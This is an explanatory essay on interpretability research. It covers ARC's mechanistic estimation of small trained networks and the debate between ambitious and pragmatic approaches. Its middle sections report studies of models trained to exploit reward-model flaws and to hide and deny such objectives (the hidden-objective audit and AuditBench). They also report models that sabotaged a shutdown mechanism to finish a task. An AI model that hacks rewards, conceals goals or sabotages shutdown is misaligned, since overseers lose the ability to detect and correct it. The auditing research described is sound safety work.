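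That is also why this result doesn't yet help with trained networks. Training can make a particular combination of many neurons important, and an algorithm that tracks only the simplest combinations would miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to supply the missing information as advice, but hasn't shown how. In 2026 it started a public contest on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the problem "remarkably hard" for trained networks and says existing methods fail as networks get deeper, even when the weights are random. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows contestants to use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it. A winning entry based on sampling would be evidence against that expectation.

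### From 32 weights to 432

The problem gets harder quickly as networks grow, as ARC found with networks trained to pick the second-largest number in a list. ARC estimated the error rate of a 10-weight network with only a handful of calculations, where testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples. A 32-weight network reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's method of estimating that network's accuracy was only about as efficient as sampling, but the analysis also let ARC build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

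The network with 432 weights takes ten numbers as input, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what some of the neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that. After the numbers 3 and 7, they hold 3 and 4. If the next number is 5, they change to 7 and 0. Other neurons use these values to compute the largest number with one particular number left out.

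These values help find the second-largest number, because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and the second-largest then becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

But this does not explain the trained network's accuracy. ARC had used the simple pattern of connections around five neurons, and most of the other eleven have more tangled ones. It also had no way to track the errors in its approximate descriptions, which grow as it describes more complex neurons. As a result, it couldn't use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would typically give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points, in very little time.

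ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method must do well on average over many versions of the network with slightly altered weights.

Nobody appears to have published a solution. A participant on the forum LessWrong, martin keane, reported that he was "getting close". He found that the set of active neurons settles into a stable pattern after a large number arrives. While the pattern lasts, the network only multiplies and adds, so he can combine many steps into one and study the result with standard methods. He also described how the network represents the positions of the two largest numbers along a spiral in its activations. This is progress in understanding how the network works, but the challenge requires an estimate of the network's accuracy.

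The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that producing such an estimate for the 432-weight network would be a major breakthrough. Language models with billions of weights can easily do the same task, so a method that fails on this small network has little prospect of completely explaining one of them. ARC says it has no non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. In the same post, it calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

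### Searching for a hidden objective

With large models, researchers have compared internal and output-only methods by asking whether investigators can discover something that a model's makers have hidden in it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective as well as a list of habits.

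Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so this result is weaker evidence for looking inside than it is often taken to be. Someone could guess the objective by reading training documents that describe the flaws, without understanding any activations. To separate the effects of the two advantages, Marks and colleagues would have needed a team with the weights but not the data, and preferably several teams of each kind.

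A larger comparison from 2026 was less favourable to internal methods. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested alone didn't make the agent more successful, so part of the difficulty may be interpreting internal evidence rather than obtaining it.

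These studies measure discovery, and a method can discover a behaviour without explaining it. A tester who finds that a model puts chocolate in everything still doesn't know whether the cause is a general objective or a preference for chocolate learned from recipes in the training data. But for finding out whether something is wrong with a model, the AuditBench result is a good reason to start with prompts.

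### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Results like these have divided the researchers who study networks' internal workings. Some have the ambitious aim of understanding networks completely, or nearly so, while pragmatists want to solve particular problems using whatever internal or behavioural method works best.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had been disappointing for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better than one that used the autoencoder's features. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December it argued that researchers should try simple methods first and choose problems on which they can measure progress.

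The winning classifier also read the model's activations, so the result shows that finding intelligible features added nothing to a use of those activations that took fewer resources. It doesn't show that testing is enough. Another example from the team supports testing more directly. Other researchers had found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Members of the team read the models' written reasoning and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Changing the input had explained the behaviour at least well enough to reject self-preservation as the cause.

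In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly against the ambitious aim. They said that large models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to compress billions of weights into a mechanism simple enough for a person to grasp. As evidence, they cited a series of methods that had attracted great interest and then proved unreliable or of little use. They recommended working from the top down, by studying large patterns of activations that correspond to properties such as honesty, without first explaining individual neurons and circuits.

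Past disappointments are fair evidence about where to spend money, but weaker evidence about what is possible. Defenders of the ambitious aim can point to modular addition, where researchers eventually explained the steps of a network they had not understood at first, well enough to prove things about those steps. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of these defenders, can also point to the small circuits that he and his colleagues found in models with very few nonzero weights. The reason to persist is that a method that works on today's failures may miss new kinds, whereas someone who understood the whole mechanism could see what it would do in untested circumstances.

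ARC's criticism of the ambitious side is instead that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It calls its own approach ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not count as interpretability because no person needs to understand the result.

On current evidence, the pragmatists have better advice for anyone assessing a large model now. The ambitious argument is about a benefit that no one has yet obtained from a large model, and the 432-weight network suggests that this benefit is a long way off.

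### Is a better estimate an explanation?

For a network trained to do a task well, ARC defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied to practical value.

This standard has the advantage of letting us compare explanations. If a network chooses among ten numbers, we can estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent by assuming that it guesses. ARC counts this as a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one. A better explanation has to give a more accurate estimate without using too much computing time. A plausible story about a few neurons gets no credit until someone can use it to calculate an estimate.

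Accuracy doesn't make an estimate explanatory. Sampling estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy very well but doesn't explain it. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, searching for inputs gave better estimates than reasoning about activations, though it revealed less about what happens inside the model. Understanding can also come before estimation. ARC knows what several of the 432-weight network's neurons do and can use that knowledge to build a better network, even though it can't yet calculate how often the original is right.

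Only the requirement that the estimate follow from the network's structure could make it an explanation, and ARC hasn't defined that part of the principle. Even a deduction may explain only a little. The algorithm for random networks deduces an average from the weights, but it uses all of them and doesn't identify a few that matter. Someone who asked why one output has a higher average than another would get a long calculation, which would tell them little more than a list of the weights.

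ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions, which brings estimation closer to explanation. An estimator that could predict how the output would change for any new context would provide the kind of information that Woodward's criterion requires. A tester can provide it too, by running the network again for each question. If the principle is true, then once the explanation has been found, the structural estimator will never do worse than that tester with the same compute. Where it does much better, it must be using something about the network that the tester's samples don't contain.
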